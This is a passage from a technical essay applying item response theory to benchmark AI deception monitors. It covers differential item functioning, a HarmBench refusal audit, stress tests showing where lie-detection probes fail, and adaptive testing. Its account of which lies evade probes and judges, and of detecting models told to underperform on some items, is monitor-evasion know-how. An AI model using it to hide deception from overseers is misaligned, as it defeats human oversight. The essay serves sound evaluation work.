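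1. In the first fit, the item has the same difficulty and discrimination for both groups.
2. In the second fit, the item has separate values for each group.
3. In both fits, a set of anchor items keeps the same parameters for both groups, and the groups may differ in their average skill and its spread.
4. Twice the difference in log-likelihood measures the DIF. Without DIF, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time under the Rasch model, and 5.99 under the two-parameter model.

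Letting average skill differ in step 3 is essential. If the software forces the two averages to be equal, a real difference in skill will show up as a difference in the item parameters.

### Matching on a contaminated score

The analyst needs a measure of skill to match monitors, and the obvious one is their score on the same test. But if some items are biased, the score is biased too. ETS's *DIF Primer* acknowledges the concern that using possibly biased scores to search for biased items is circular.

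The size of the problem is easy to estimate under the Rasch model. Suppose that a share w of the items are harder for probes by an amount δ and the rest are fair. A probe then gets roughly the same total score as a reader whose skill is lower by wδ. When the analyst matches probes and readers on total score, each biased item seems to favour readers by only (1 − w)δ, and each fair item seems to favour probes by wδ.

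Suppose each biased item has the DIF of the worked example, 2.48 on the delta scale:

| Share of biased items | Apparent DIF, biased items | Apparent DIF, fair items |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (only the item tested) | −2.48 | 0 |
| 30% | −1.74 | +0.74 |
| 50% | −1.24 | +1.24 |
| 100% | 0 | – |

If half the items favour one kind of monitor, the two halves of the test look equally biased in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the responses which half is fair. If all the items favour that kind, the analysis can't detect the bias, which looks like a difference in skill.

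Purification deals with milder contamination. The analyst runs the DIF test once, removes the suspect items from the matching score, and tests every item again using only the remaining anchors. ETS runs a preliminary analysis of this kind. In the 30% case, a first pass with enough monitors would flag the biased items and keep the fair ones, and a second pass would recover the true values. Zheng and Yang (2026) ran three rounds in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, each time keeping the half of the items with the least DIF.

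Purification fails when most items share the bias, because it then discards the fair items. It may not help in milder cases either. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013) simulated the method in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures* and found that, contrary to a common assumption, it doesn't always give more accurate results. For deception monitors, it is safer to start by choosing anchors by their content, before looking at any responses. Good anchors have reliable labels and give both kinds of monitor enough evidence to succeed. One example is a lie that the transcript contradicts and that an ordinary probe also detects.

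### Why real pools are often too small

Maeda and Lu say ordinary DIF analysis needs hundreds, if not thousands, of test-takers per group for each item. In their data from US school tests, an average of about 1,300 girls and 1,400 boys answered each item, and the standard error of delta was 0.27.

The worked example had 150 monitors and a standard error of 0.92. It would need about 440 monitors to detect a delta of 1.5 four times out of five. With 30 monitors in the same proportions, the standard error rises to about 2.1, and an observed odds ratio would have to be above about 5 to differ significantly from 1.

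Even these figures assume that the monitors are independent. If the 150 rows are ten variants each of 15 methods, and the errors of variants of the same method have a correlation of 0.5, the rows provide about as much information as 27 independent monitors. The standard error of delta is then about 2.2, and the item's DIF is no longer distinguishable from zero.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, with 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. They used Mantel–Haenszel and logistic regression instead of an IRT analysis with purified anchors, because nobody has established that the IRT analysis works for groups so small and closely related. They note that the same doubts apply to the simpler tests.

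Small pools also make false flags a larger share of the total. Testing 1,000 fair items at the 5% level produces about 50 false flags. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the testing company ACT, warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable proportion of the flags may be false.

With a few dozen monitors, it makes more sense to test groups of items than single items. The analyst can average each monitor's residuals over all the lies of one type, then average the results across monitors that use the same method. Comparing nine reader methods with six probe methods then uses 15 data points, which avoids overstating the amount of evidence.

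### An audit of HarmBench

In October 2026, Stewart and colleagues published their audit of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that language models should refuse. The respondents were 81 language models, and a model passed an item only if two judges both gave its response the top safety score. They kept 398 of the 400 items and sorted the models into three bands of fitted refusal ability. They also simulated 5,000 response matrices without differential item functioning (DIF) to set a cutoff that accounts for testing many items at once.

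| Ability used for matching | Mantel–Haenszel flags | Logistic flags |
|---|---|---|
| One score for all items | 13 | 17 |
| Separate scores for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and copyright | 1 | 2 |
| Separate scores for seven kinds of harm | 2 | 5 |

These counts, which compare OpenAI with Anthropic, fall sharply once the analysis matches models on a more specific score, as one would expect if the single score combines several skills. If success on an item depends partly on a second skill, with weight a₂, and two groups of equal overall ability differ by m on that skill, the item shows DIF of a₂m. HarmBench seems to require more than one skill, since three scores predicted held-out responses better than one. The copyright items differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on having memorised it.

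The fall in flags doesn't prove that the developers' models behave alike on specific items. The separate scores are calculated from the items under test, so a real difference between developers can affect the scores instead of producing flags. Two of the Mantel–Haenszel flags also remained among the cybercrime items.

The audit also compared closed models with open ones. The closed models averaged 0.776 and the open ones 0.507, but the audit flagged no items under any of the matching scores. Two groups can therefore differ widely in average performance without detectable DIF. However, with 81 related models and a cutoff strict enough for 398 tests, the audit would miss moderate DIF, so some items may still favour one group.

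### The same items in other languages

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, published in November 2026, compares versions of the same item in different languages. About 100 language models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, answered translations of two benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and the version of MMLU used has 400 questions on academic and professional subjects in seven languages.

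*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* uses English as the reference language. The researchers chose the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors. They used these anchors to align each language's scale with the English one, then tested whether each remaining item was still harder or easier than in English.

| | MGSM | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
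| Items flagged, average over languages | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range between languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average shift in difficulty | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Swahili had the highest share of flagged items on MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. Across both benchmarks, a flagged item's chance of a correct answer changed by about 38 percentage points. These shifts are too large and too common for a developer to assume that a translated lie is as hard to detect as the original, even if the translated test as a whole is no harder.

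The analysis shows which items are unstable but not why. A mistranslated number, an unfamiliar setting or a model's weak grasp of Telugu grammar could each produce the same shift. With a pool of 30 monitors, the analysis would detect fewer unstable items. If each monitor had a 50% chance of judging either version of an item correctly, and the two sets of verdicts were independent, a shift would have to exceed about 1.0 to be significant even if only one item were tested.

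### Items that turn a probe's cues against it

Nobody appears to have run a formal differential item functioning (DIF) analysis on deception monitors, but tests of individual probes show how an item can favour one kind of monitor. A probe that has learned a cue from its training data does badly on any item where that cue suggests the wrong answer, while a judge that can check the facts may still classify the item correctly.

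von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three datasets in which truth runs against one such cue:

- **Likelihood.** A quiz awards points for false answers over many rounds, so that a false answer becomes much more probable than a true one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt assigns the model a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree.
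- **Instruction compliance.** The prompt requires an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears in round brackets, and the false answer, 11, in square ones.

The test covered eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. On Llama-3.3-70B, all but one of the nine scored below chance on the compliance set, with AUROCs from 0.032 to 0.393. The low-scoring probes ranked the true answer that broke the formatting rule as more deceptive than the false answer that obeyed it. The exception, a probe built from the single question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956, but it scored 0 on the persona-belief set, so it hardly counts as robust.

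The results depended heavily on the target model. These are the compliance scores for five of the probes:

| What the probe learned from | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.170 | 0.074 | 0.285 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.393 | 0.113 | 0.795 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.141 | 0.625 | 0.990 |
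| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.032 | 0.989 | 0.355 |

On Gemma 4, only four of the nine were below chance. The same formatting item could therefore be very hard for a "did you lie?" probe on Llama and trivial for one on Gemma 4. A single DIF estimate for "probes" would average over the two models.

von Klinski and colleagues found a similar reversal with longer replies. They asked models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician and collected the characters' false answers along with the ordinary assistant's true ones. The "did you lie?" probe on Llama scored 0.901 when each answer kept its original prompt. When both answers followed the character's prompt, it scored 0.328. With both after the ordinary assistant's prompt, it scored 0.991, so moving an answer to a new prompt can't by itself explain the failure. What matters is whether the prompt favours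 the true answer or the false one.

The group then trained a probe on true and false statements and on questions whose prompt required the wrong answer. The probe scored at least 0.988 on all three cue tests for all three models. These scores are high partly by design, because the training data broke the link between truth and compliance. The probe's scores of 0.900 to 0.988 on the role-play answers are better evidence that the change in training data helped.

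Some items in these datasets may not contain lies under a stricter definition, which limits their use for measuring deception. In the formatting test, the researchers wrote the false answers into the transcript, so the target model never chose to lie. In the role-play test, a statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant believes, even if the model has taken on the character's beliefs. The results still show that many probes respond to the wrong cue.

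### Items with nothing to read

Al Zami and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the wording gives no help. They compared lies and honest answers in the knowledge report that deny knowledge in exactly the same words. A transcript reader's only clue is then the question, which helps because the model is more likely to be able to answer some hazardous questions than others. Al Zami and colleagues note that the judge tested in Liars' Bench, the strongest monitor overall, could not detect the knowledge report's lies.

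Access to activations wasn't enough either. The researchers scored the replies along 1,000 random directions in Llama's activations, and the middle 95% of the AUROCs extended up to 0.733. Their three main role-play directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, no better than some of the random ones. One of the three, built from characters who deny what they know, had a balanced accuracy of 0.910 on the full dataset, but it was detecting denials rather than lies. It flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

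The direction meant to detect whether the model knows the answer did better:

| Target model | Lies with fixed wording | Knowledge direction, AUROC | Top of the random range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 78 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 494 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | not given here | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 34 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

For Qwen and Gemma, the researchers had to rebuild comparable sets from the raw files, and Gemma's set is too small to support a conclusion. On Llama, an ordinary probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.779, about the same as the knowledge direction's score. Both scores may partly reflect differences in topic, since the lies and the honest denials answer different questions.

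Items like these would probably favour some probes over transcript readers, and knowledge probes over role-play probes. On the full knowledge report, where most honest answers don't deny knowledge, any monitor that reacts to a denial could have an advantage.

### What to do with a flagged item

A flag shows that two groups perform differently on an item at equal estimated skill. If the cause of the difference has nothing to do with detecting deception, the analyst should repair or remove the item. If the cause is part of the task, the item should stay, and the report should show how each group did on it.

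The first category includes items with wrong labels and lies whose translation changes a number. It also includes datasets in which every lie happens to break a formatting rule, because these favour probes that detect broken rules. Lies with the same wording as an honest denial belong in the second category, because an auditor choosing a monitor needs to know which monitors can detect them.

Although formatting is irrelevant to deception, removing the items in which the lie obeys the formatting rule would hide a probe's mistaken reliance on that cue. It is better to balance the cue, so that lies and honest answers obey the rule equally often. A probe that tracks only compliance then scores about 0.5, while one that detects lies keeps its score.

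School tests show why removing flagged items automatically is a mistake. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the text of about 42,000 test items, then looked for the words that drove the predictions. Many of the words belonged to topics that the tests covered on purpose. Words that predicted an advantage for girls, for example, tended to appear in writing items. Girls may write better than boys with the same overall score, and writing items may be flagged only because the tests contain fewer of them. The flags in a test of monitors would likewise depend on its mix of lies. False denials of knowledge would be flagged as favouring probes if most items were lies that a reader can catch, and those other lies would be flagged as favouring readers if most items were false denials.

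Keeping flagged items can affect close rankings. In the middle band of the worked example, 67% of readers and 40% of probes succeeded. Ten such items in a test of 100 would put a reader about 2.7 points ahead of an equally skilled probe. Items that favour probes could cancel this lead, and more items that favour readers could add to it. The textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* describes both effects.

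Zheng and Yang measured the effect on real rankings. They compared five families of language models on five benchmarks, after allowing for up to 128 dimensions of ability. They split the accounts that had uploaded the models into two halves, used one half to find the items with the least DIF between families, and ranked the other half's models on those items. The overall order barely changed. But among pairs of models from different families that had originally scored within one percentage point of each other, 31–47% swapped places on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11–25% for the same number of similar items chosen at random. On the fifth benchmark, the low-DIF items produced no more swaps than the random ones.

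No family gained consistently. Two language models labelled the items' content, but no feature reliably explained the DIF. Zheng and Yang therefore don't recommend removing the items or treating the reduced test as the better measure. For monitors, a reduced test like this is useful as a second ranking. If a probe and a judge score one point apart and swap ranks when the flagged items are removed, the data don't support calling either one better overall.

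## Building a more informative test and choosing items adaptively

We learn little about a monitor's skill when it catches a crude lie, because almost any monitor would have caught it. We learn far more from a lie that the monitor had an even chance of missing. With item response theory, we can calculate how much we would learn from each lie, a quantity psychometricians call information. Test developers can use it to decide which lies to add to a test and, in adaptive testing, which transcript to give a monitor next.

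### Information and standard error

Under the two-parameter model, an item with discrimination a gives this much information about a monitor of skill θ:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P),

where P is the monitor's chance of success on the item. Information peaks where P is 50%, and doubling the discrimination quadruples that peak. If the items are locally independent, the test's information is the sum over its items, and the standard error of the monitor's skill is

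SE = 1/√(total information).

A standard error of 0.3 therefore takes a total of about 11.1. With a = 1, the number of items this requires depends heavily on how easy they are:

| Chance of success | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 45 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 70 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 124 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 234 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1,123 |

A monitor that succeeds on 95% of the items needs a test five times as long as one that succeeds on half of them.

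Matched pairs need a different target if weak monitors guess, because a 50% success rate then shows no skill at all. With a floor of c, the information is

I(θ) = a² × (1 − P)/P × ((P − c)/(1 − c))².

When the guessing rate c is 0.5 and the discrimination a is 1, the most informative pair is one that the monitor gets right 81% of the time, and it provides only 0.09 units of Fisher information. Estimating the monitor's ability with a standard error of 0.3 therefore requires at least 124 pairs.

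### Finding the gaps in a test

An information curve plots the test's total information against skill. The analyst chooses the range of skill that matters, draws a line at the total that gives the target standard error, and looks for places in that range where the curve falls below the line. The range should start at the weakest monitor anyone would consider using and end somewhat above the best current one, because the test will also have to measure later monitors.

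A hypothetical test has 200 items, all with a = 1. Of these, 120 have difficulty −2, 60 have difficulty −1 and 20 have difficulty 0. The developers want a standard error of 0.3 or less for skill levels from 0 to 3.

| Skill | Total information | Standard error | With 34 new items of difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 15.7 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

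The test lacks precision above a skill of about 1.5, and adding 34 hard items closes this gap. It would take about 600 more items of the existing mix to reach the same precision at a skill of 3.

Nobody knows how difficult a new lie is until monitors have judged it, so writers should aim for a spread of difficulties and produce more candidates than the test needs. The analyst can then run the candidates on monitors whose skill has been measured with existing items, and fit each candidate separately. *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (2026) describes a simple and widely used version, which treats each skill estimate as exact. This biases the new items' discriminations towards zero. As a rough guide, if skills have a standard deviation of 1, an item with a true discrimination of 1 will be estimated about 10% too low when the skills' standard errors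 are 0.3, and about 30% too low when they are 0.6. Averaging over each monitor's plausible range of skill reduces the bias.

Estimating the difficulty of hard candidates also requires strong monitors. A monitor with a skill of 0 would succeed on a lie of difficulty 3 only 5% of the time, so we could barely tell from its failures whether a lie's difficulty was 3 or 5.

Because the formula squares a, an item with a flipped label can look as informative as a sound one if the analyst lets discriminations take either sign. Choosing items by information before screening the labels could therefore fill the test with mislabeled items. Balkır and colleagues excluded every item on which weaker models tended to score higher. In deception detection, a reviewer should look at such items before dropping them.

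### What makes a lie hard

A lie is usually harder to detect when the transcript contains less evidence of it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test of seven kinds of lie in which every detector did worst on lies that could not be identified from the transcript alone.

How confidently a model lies also affects how hard the lie is for some monitors to detect. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) prompted Gemma 2 9B to conceal answers it knew, then grouped the lies by how confidently it gave the wrong answer. As confidence rose, the AUROC of a detector that used only the model's output probabilities fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while that of a detector that used activations stayed near 0.95. Confident lies like these would help rank output-based monitors but add little for ranking activation-based ones. The result comes from one model with one way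 of lying.

Lies also seem harder to detect when the model telling them is weak. Cooney and colleagues ran four detectors on prompted lies from 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. Switching to weaker target models could therefore make a test harder, but it would probably be a mistake, because a weak model may have no firm belief for its answer to contradict and auditors worry mostly about strong models.

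Some lies seem hard to detect only because of a choice in the monitor's design. In Moustafa and colleagues' study, a simple probe on Mistral scored 0.64 on the harm-pressure choice dataset when it read a layer a fifth of the way through the network, but 0.31 when it read one two thirds of the way through. On the convincing game, the deeper layer was better (0.84 against 0.76). If all the probes in a calibration pool use the same depth, the estimated difficulties partly reflect that depth.

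Anthropic notes that lie detectors score only assertions, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. Adding misleading omissions to the test would probably lower most monitors' scores, but the test would then measure more than lie detection.

Writers can also make an item hard in ways that have nothing to do with deception. They can bury the lie in pages of irrelevant text, choose a subject so obscure that no judge knows the facts, or phrase the question so vaguely that the answer is neither true nor false. One safeguard is to change one feature at a time and make the same change to the honest answer. Wording a lie more like an honest answer is a fair way to make an item harder, but padding a transcript to fifty pages is fair only if the monitor will have to read transcripts that long when deployed.

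### Adaptive testing, step by step

A fixed test spends many items on monitors for which they are far too easy or too hard. Computerized adaptive testing chooses each item using the monitor's results so far. A version for deception monitors could work like this:

1. Start with a skill of 0, the pool's average, and a standard error of 1.
2. Choose the type of lie that is furthest below its target share of the test.
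3. Among the unused items of that type, find the five with the most information at the current skill estimate, and pick one of them at random.
4. Run the monitor on the item and record whether it succeeds.
5. Update the skill estimate and its standard error.
6. Stop if the standard error has reached its target and the test has met its minimum length and content targets, or if the test has reached its maximum length. Otherwise, return to step 2.

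The random pick in step 3 and the limits in step 6 come from *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), whose system, ATLAS, gives every model between 30 and 500 items. Step 2 resembles a method called spiraling, which addresses a problem with picking items one at a time. *Capitalization on item calibration error in computer adaptive testing* (van der Linden, 2005) explains that this approach tailors the test to each test-taker but makes it hard to guarantee a balanced test.

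For a worked example, take a bank of five items and aim for two fabrications to every false denial of knowledge:

| Item | Type | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fabrication | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | Fabrication | 1.5 | 1 |
| C | Fabrication | 2 | 2 |
| D | False denial | 1 | 0.5 |
| E | False denial | 1 | −1 |

With so few items, the algorithm chooses the most informative one of the required type instead of picking at random. After each result, it re-estimates skill as the most probable value given a standard normal prior and all the results so far. The prior counts as one unit of information.

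| Step | Item | Information | Result | New skill | New standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.56 | Success | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | D | 0.25 | Success | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 3 | B | 0.55 | Failure | 0.50 | 0.67 |

At step 2, item B would have given almost twice as much information as D (0.49), but the test had too few denials. After step 3, reducing the standard error of the monitor's skill estimate to 0.3 would take at least 16 more items with a = 1.5, each with a difficulty close to the monitor's skill.

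If the matching works, the monitor should succeed on about half of the items, but this is a poor check on a short test. Hirose (2025) explains in *Analytics of Adaptive Online Testing in Practice Over a Decade* that the success rate may not approach 50% until the test has many items, even when the algorithm is working properly.

When the goal is a ranking, testing every monitor to the same standard error wastes effort on monitors that are clearly far apart. Balkır and colleagues instead keep testing only the models whose order is still uncertain, and favour the cheaper model in each uncertain pair. They stop when they are 95% confident about every neighbouring pair or when the budget runs out, and report unresolved pairs as ties. Compared with giving every model the same number of items, this saved 32% of the items and 39% of the cost, but lowered the average rank correlation with the full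 results from 0.78 to 0.75. The 95% confidence applies to each pair separately, so with five models the chance of at least one wrong order could be as high as 18%.

### How much adaptive testing has saved

On safety benchmarks, choosing items adaptively improved very short tests but gave little or no advantage in longer ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated items on three quarters of their language models and predicted the other models' full benchmark scores. With about ten adaptively chosen items, the prediction error was 18–34% lower than with ten random items on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. At 25 items, the advantage shrank to 4–21%. By 50 items, random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

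Random sampling had an advantage in this comparison because the target was the average score over the whole benchmark. A random sample estimates that average without bias, and the estimate tends to get more accurate as items are added. An adaptive test has to convert estimated skill into a predicted score using the item parameters, and a longer test doesn't remove errors in those parameters.

Adaptive selection kept its advantage longer on a combined score for all eight benchmarks. At 25 items, its error was 22% lower than that of random selection, which needed about 55 items to match it. But scoring all eight benchmarks in the same direction helped more than any selection method. With 25 random items, it raised the rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.82.

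Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, measured how well a short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten held-out models. The table gives the rank correlations:

| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
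| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | Over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Even on AIR-Bench, the advantage had almost disappeared by 38 items (0.94 against 0.93). Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that the benchmark has few highly discriminating items and the algorithm soon uses them up. They expected the largest gains where discriminations vary most relative to their average, because such benchmarks have a few excellent items to find. This holds only loosely, since SimpleSafety's discriminations vary least of the six, yet it shows one of the largest gains.

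SafetyBench contradicts the rule in the other direction. Its discriminations vary widely, but adaptive selection clearly lost at longer lengths. The small calibration pool may explain this. The group had results from only 29 models on SafetyBench and held out ten, so it estimated the discriminations of up to 11,435 items from 19 models, and much of the apparent variation could be noise. A fixed subset drawn equally from four bands of difficulty reached 0.91 at the same length, which also suggests that the algorithm was choosing the wrong items. However, WMDP had just as few models, and adaptive selection still helped a little.

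The two groups also disagree about HarmBench. Spagliardi's group found no gain over random items at 9 or 17 items, while Fonseca Rivera's group found a gain at about ten. Both results could be right, because the groups used different models and measured success differently, one by the order of the models and the other by the error in their scores. Still, a developer couldn't count on a gain that depends on which models and measure are used.

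Li and colleagues had a much larger calibration pool, with more than 3,000 models, and needed only 30–89 items per benchmark. They compared ATLAS with 100 random items:

| Benchmark | ATLAS items | Error in skill, ATLAS | Error in skill, random | Error in accuracy, ATLAS | Error in accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
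| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 0.020 | 0.024 |

ATLAS was clearly better than random items at recovering the skill estimates from the full benchmark. It predicted plain accuracy roughly as well as the random items did, using about half as many. The saving is therefore closer to 50% than to the 90% that the group reports compared with running whole benchmarks.

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), most selection methods were also about equal to random choice by 64 items, although the best adaptive method stayed ahead. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found no reliable advantage over random items at any length. Its explanation is that the target ranking came from the same fitted model that scored the short tests, so almost any reasonable subset could recover that ranking.

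### When this would help with deception monitors

Adaptive testing saves almost no compute for probes, because most of the compute goes to running the target model to get its activations, and any number of probes can reuse those activations once they are stored. EleutherAI tried hundreds of detector variants on more than 30 datasets during a single competition. Running a probe on every item gives the most precise estimate and leaves a complete response matrix for later analysis.

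The argument is stronger for monitors that cost real money per transcript, such as a large reasoning model that reads long agent logs or an investigator that questions the target model many times. The algorithm should then weigh each item's information against its cost, because one long log may cost as much as a hundred short answers. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* tried this, using question length as the measure of cost. The error of its method fell below 7% with fewer than 50,000 tokens, while random selection needed almost 400,000. Just choosing the shortest questions did not work well.

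Calibration has its own price. If N monitors each judge all J items, and a later test uses only k items, then the savings cover the calibration after

N × J/(J − k)

new monitors. For 30 calibration monitors, a bank of 1,000 items and a 50-item test, that is 32 new monitors, about as many as the published entries in *Aletheia's Quest*. Balkır and colleagues put their own break-even point at about 70 evaluations. If researchers would have run the first 30 monitors in full anyway, the calibration is free.

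Information can also guide which transcripts people review. An expert may need an hour per transcript to check what the target model believed. Developers can first run monitors that need little compute on unchecked candidates, estimate provisional difficulties, and send reviewers the candidates whose difficulties seem to fall in the gap. Some of these will look hard only because their provisional labels are wrong, so reviewers will reject a larger share of them than of a random batch.

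A third use is to protect secret items. Developers who see the whole test can tune their monitors to it, so an adaptive test shows each developer only a small part. Picking at random among the top five items helps, because an algorithm that always takes the best item will give similar monitors nearly the same test. Li and colleagues kept item exposure below 12% this way, though the overlap between tests was still 11–23%.

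A single evaluation of a new kind of lie may have no calibrated item bank to draw on. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) makes this point about new benchmarks and safety-critical tasks, and offers stopping rules that need no item parameters. With these rules, a developer could run transcripts in random order and stop once the result was precise enough.

Researchers can also try to get more information from each item. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, estimated the skill of more than 80 language models from both the correctness of their answers and the length of their reasoning. More skilled models tended to reason at greater length, so including length improved the estimates. Using length to assess judges seems risky, since a developer could raise a judge's estimated skill by making it write more. The gap between a monitor's scores for a lie and its honest partner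 is a more natural source of extra information, provided different monitors' scores are on comparable scales.

An adaptive test of 50 items can estimate a monitor's skill, but it is too short to show that the monitor meets a strict limit on false alarms. That requires a long run of honest answers. Even if a monitor flags none of 299 honest answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is still 1%.

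### How an adaptive test can mislead

Suppose an item's true discrimination is 1 but calibration estimates it at 1.5. The item then seems to give 2.25 times as much information at its peak as it really does, so the algorithm is more likely to choose it. The algorithm also stops using items whose discriminations are underestimated. Van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, trace this to a general problem with picking the best of many noisy estimates.

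In simulations by Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), reported in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, 20-item adaptive tests calibrated on 500 respondents overstated their information by about 30% over much of the skill range, and by nearly 40% at one skill level. With 1,000 respondents, the overstatement was 12–24%. It grew when the item bank was large relative to the test, and it hardly appeared when items were chosen at random. The skill estimates were affected much less than their stated precision. Overstating information by 30% makes the reported standard error about 12% too small, so a test that stops once it reaches a target standard error ends too soon.

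A pool of 30 monitors would give far worse estimates of item discrimination than 500 respondents. In the split-half check by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the most discriminating AdvBench items kept only 68% of their estimated discrimination, even with priors. Because information scales with the square of discrimination, these items would give only about 46% of the estimated information.

Olea and colleagues compared ways to reduce this bias. Choosing the item whose difficulty is closest to the current skill estimate, and ignoring discrimination, almost removed the bias but made the skill estimates less accurate. Starting with nearly random choices and giving information more weight as the test went on reduced the bias without losing accuracy. They also describe calibrating the bank twice, using one set of estimates to choose items and the other to score them. With a small pool of monitors,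 the Rasch model avoids the problem because it doesn't estimate a separate discrimination for each item, which could be overestimated.

Item parameters can also go out of date. Li and colleagues calibrated science questions on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average error in estimated skill was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. A new kind of monitor could shift the difficulties much more. If every calibration monitor is a probe or a plain judge, items that are hard for them may be easy for a monitor that interrogates the target model, and vice versa.

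A fixed short test has the same weakness, and it can fail without warning. Balkır and colleagues calibrated items on models from three developers, then ranked three models from other developers. A fixed set of the most discriminating items ranked them perfectly on five of nine combinations of dataset and metric, but tended to reverse the order on both TruthfulQA metrics (average correlations of −0.27 and −0.33). With adaptive selection, those correlations were 0.57 and 0.87. The size of the difference is uncertain because, with only three models to rank, one swap changes the correlation a lot.

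The most serious risk for deception monitors is that a single scale can hide failure on a whole type of lie. In a hypothetical item bank, all fabrications have a discrimination of 1.5 and all false denials 0.7. Any fabrication whose difficulty is within about 1.9 units of the monitor's skill gives more information than the best possible denial. Without a content rule, the algorithm will choose no denials until it runs out of such fabrications. If the test ends before then, two monitors with the same results on fabrications would get the same estimated skill and the same small standard error, even if one misses every denial and the other catches them all.

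Content targets prevent this only for types of lie that somebody has thought to label. Unexpected results can sometimes reveal other gaps. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a person-fit statistic, which flags respondents that fail easy items but pass hard ones. It flagged 80–100% of runs in which a prompt had told a model to change its behaviour on only some items, compared with 10% of normal models. An adaptive test weakens this check because it avoids items that are very easy or very hard for the monitor, which leaves few chances for a surprising result. Adding ten or twenty random items to every test partly restores the check and also shows whether the old difficulty estimates are still accurate.

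### Fixed, two-stage or fully adaptive

A two-stage test gives every monitor the same first block, then an easy, medium or hard second block depending on its score on the first. In this invented comparison, each monitor judges 50 items with a = 1. The fixed test has ten items at each whole-number difficulty from −2 to 2. The two-stage test has 20 items of difficulty 0, followed by 30 items that all have difficulty −2, all 0 or all 2. The last row assumes a bank with a perfectly matched item at every step.

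| Design | Standard error at skill 0 | Standard error at skill 2 or −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Two-stage | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Ideal adaptive | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The two-stage test gets most of the benefit with a bank of only 110 items, but it sometimes sends a monitor to the wrong block. If 14 or more successes lead to the hard block and six or fewer to the easy one, a monitor with a skill of 0 goes to one of these blocks about 12% of the time. Its skill estimate then has a standard error of 0.35, about the same as on the fixed test.

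Small blocks also let reviewers check every label and developers balance the types of lie by hand. Monitors given the same block are scored on the same transcripts, so their plain scores are comparable. Spagliardi and colleagues likewise recommend fixed subsets where simplicity and comparability matter most, and the full benchmark for one-off evaluations or small tests.

With current pools, the sensible default is to run cheap monitors on every item and give expensive ones a fixed or two-stage test, with Rasch difficulties and set quotas for each type of lie. Full adaptive testing becomes attractive once a bank has hundreds of verified items, a large and varied calibration pool, and a steady flow of expensive monitors to test. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) sensibly advises anyone using it to record every selection, check coverage and state how the final score follows from the chosen items.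 The survey also suggests repeating the whole procedure. If a second run gives the same monitor a noticeably different score, the remedies are to recalibrate, add more random items or run the full test.

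## Reporting monitor skill, and when simpler summaries are enough

A skill estimate depends on the calibration pool and on the mix of lies in the test, so a report should describe both and give ordinary scores alongside the fitted ones.

### A filled-in example

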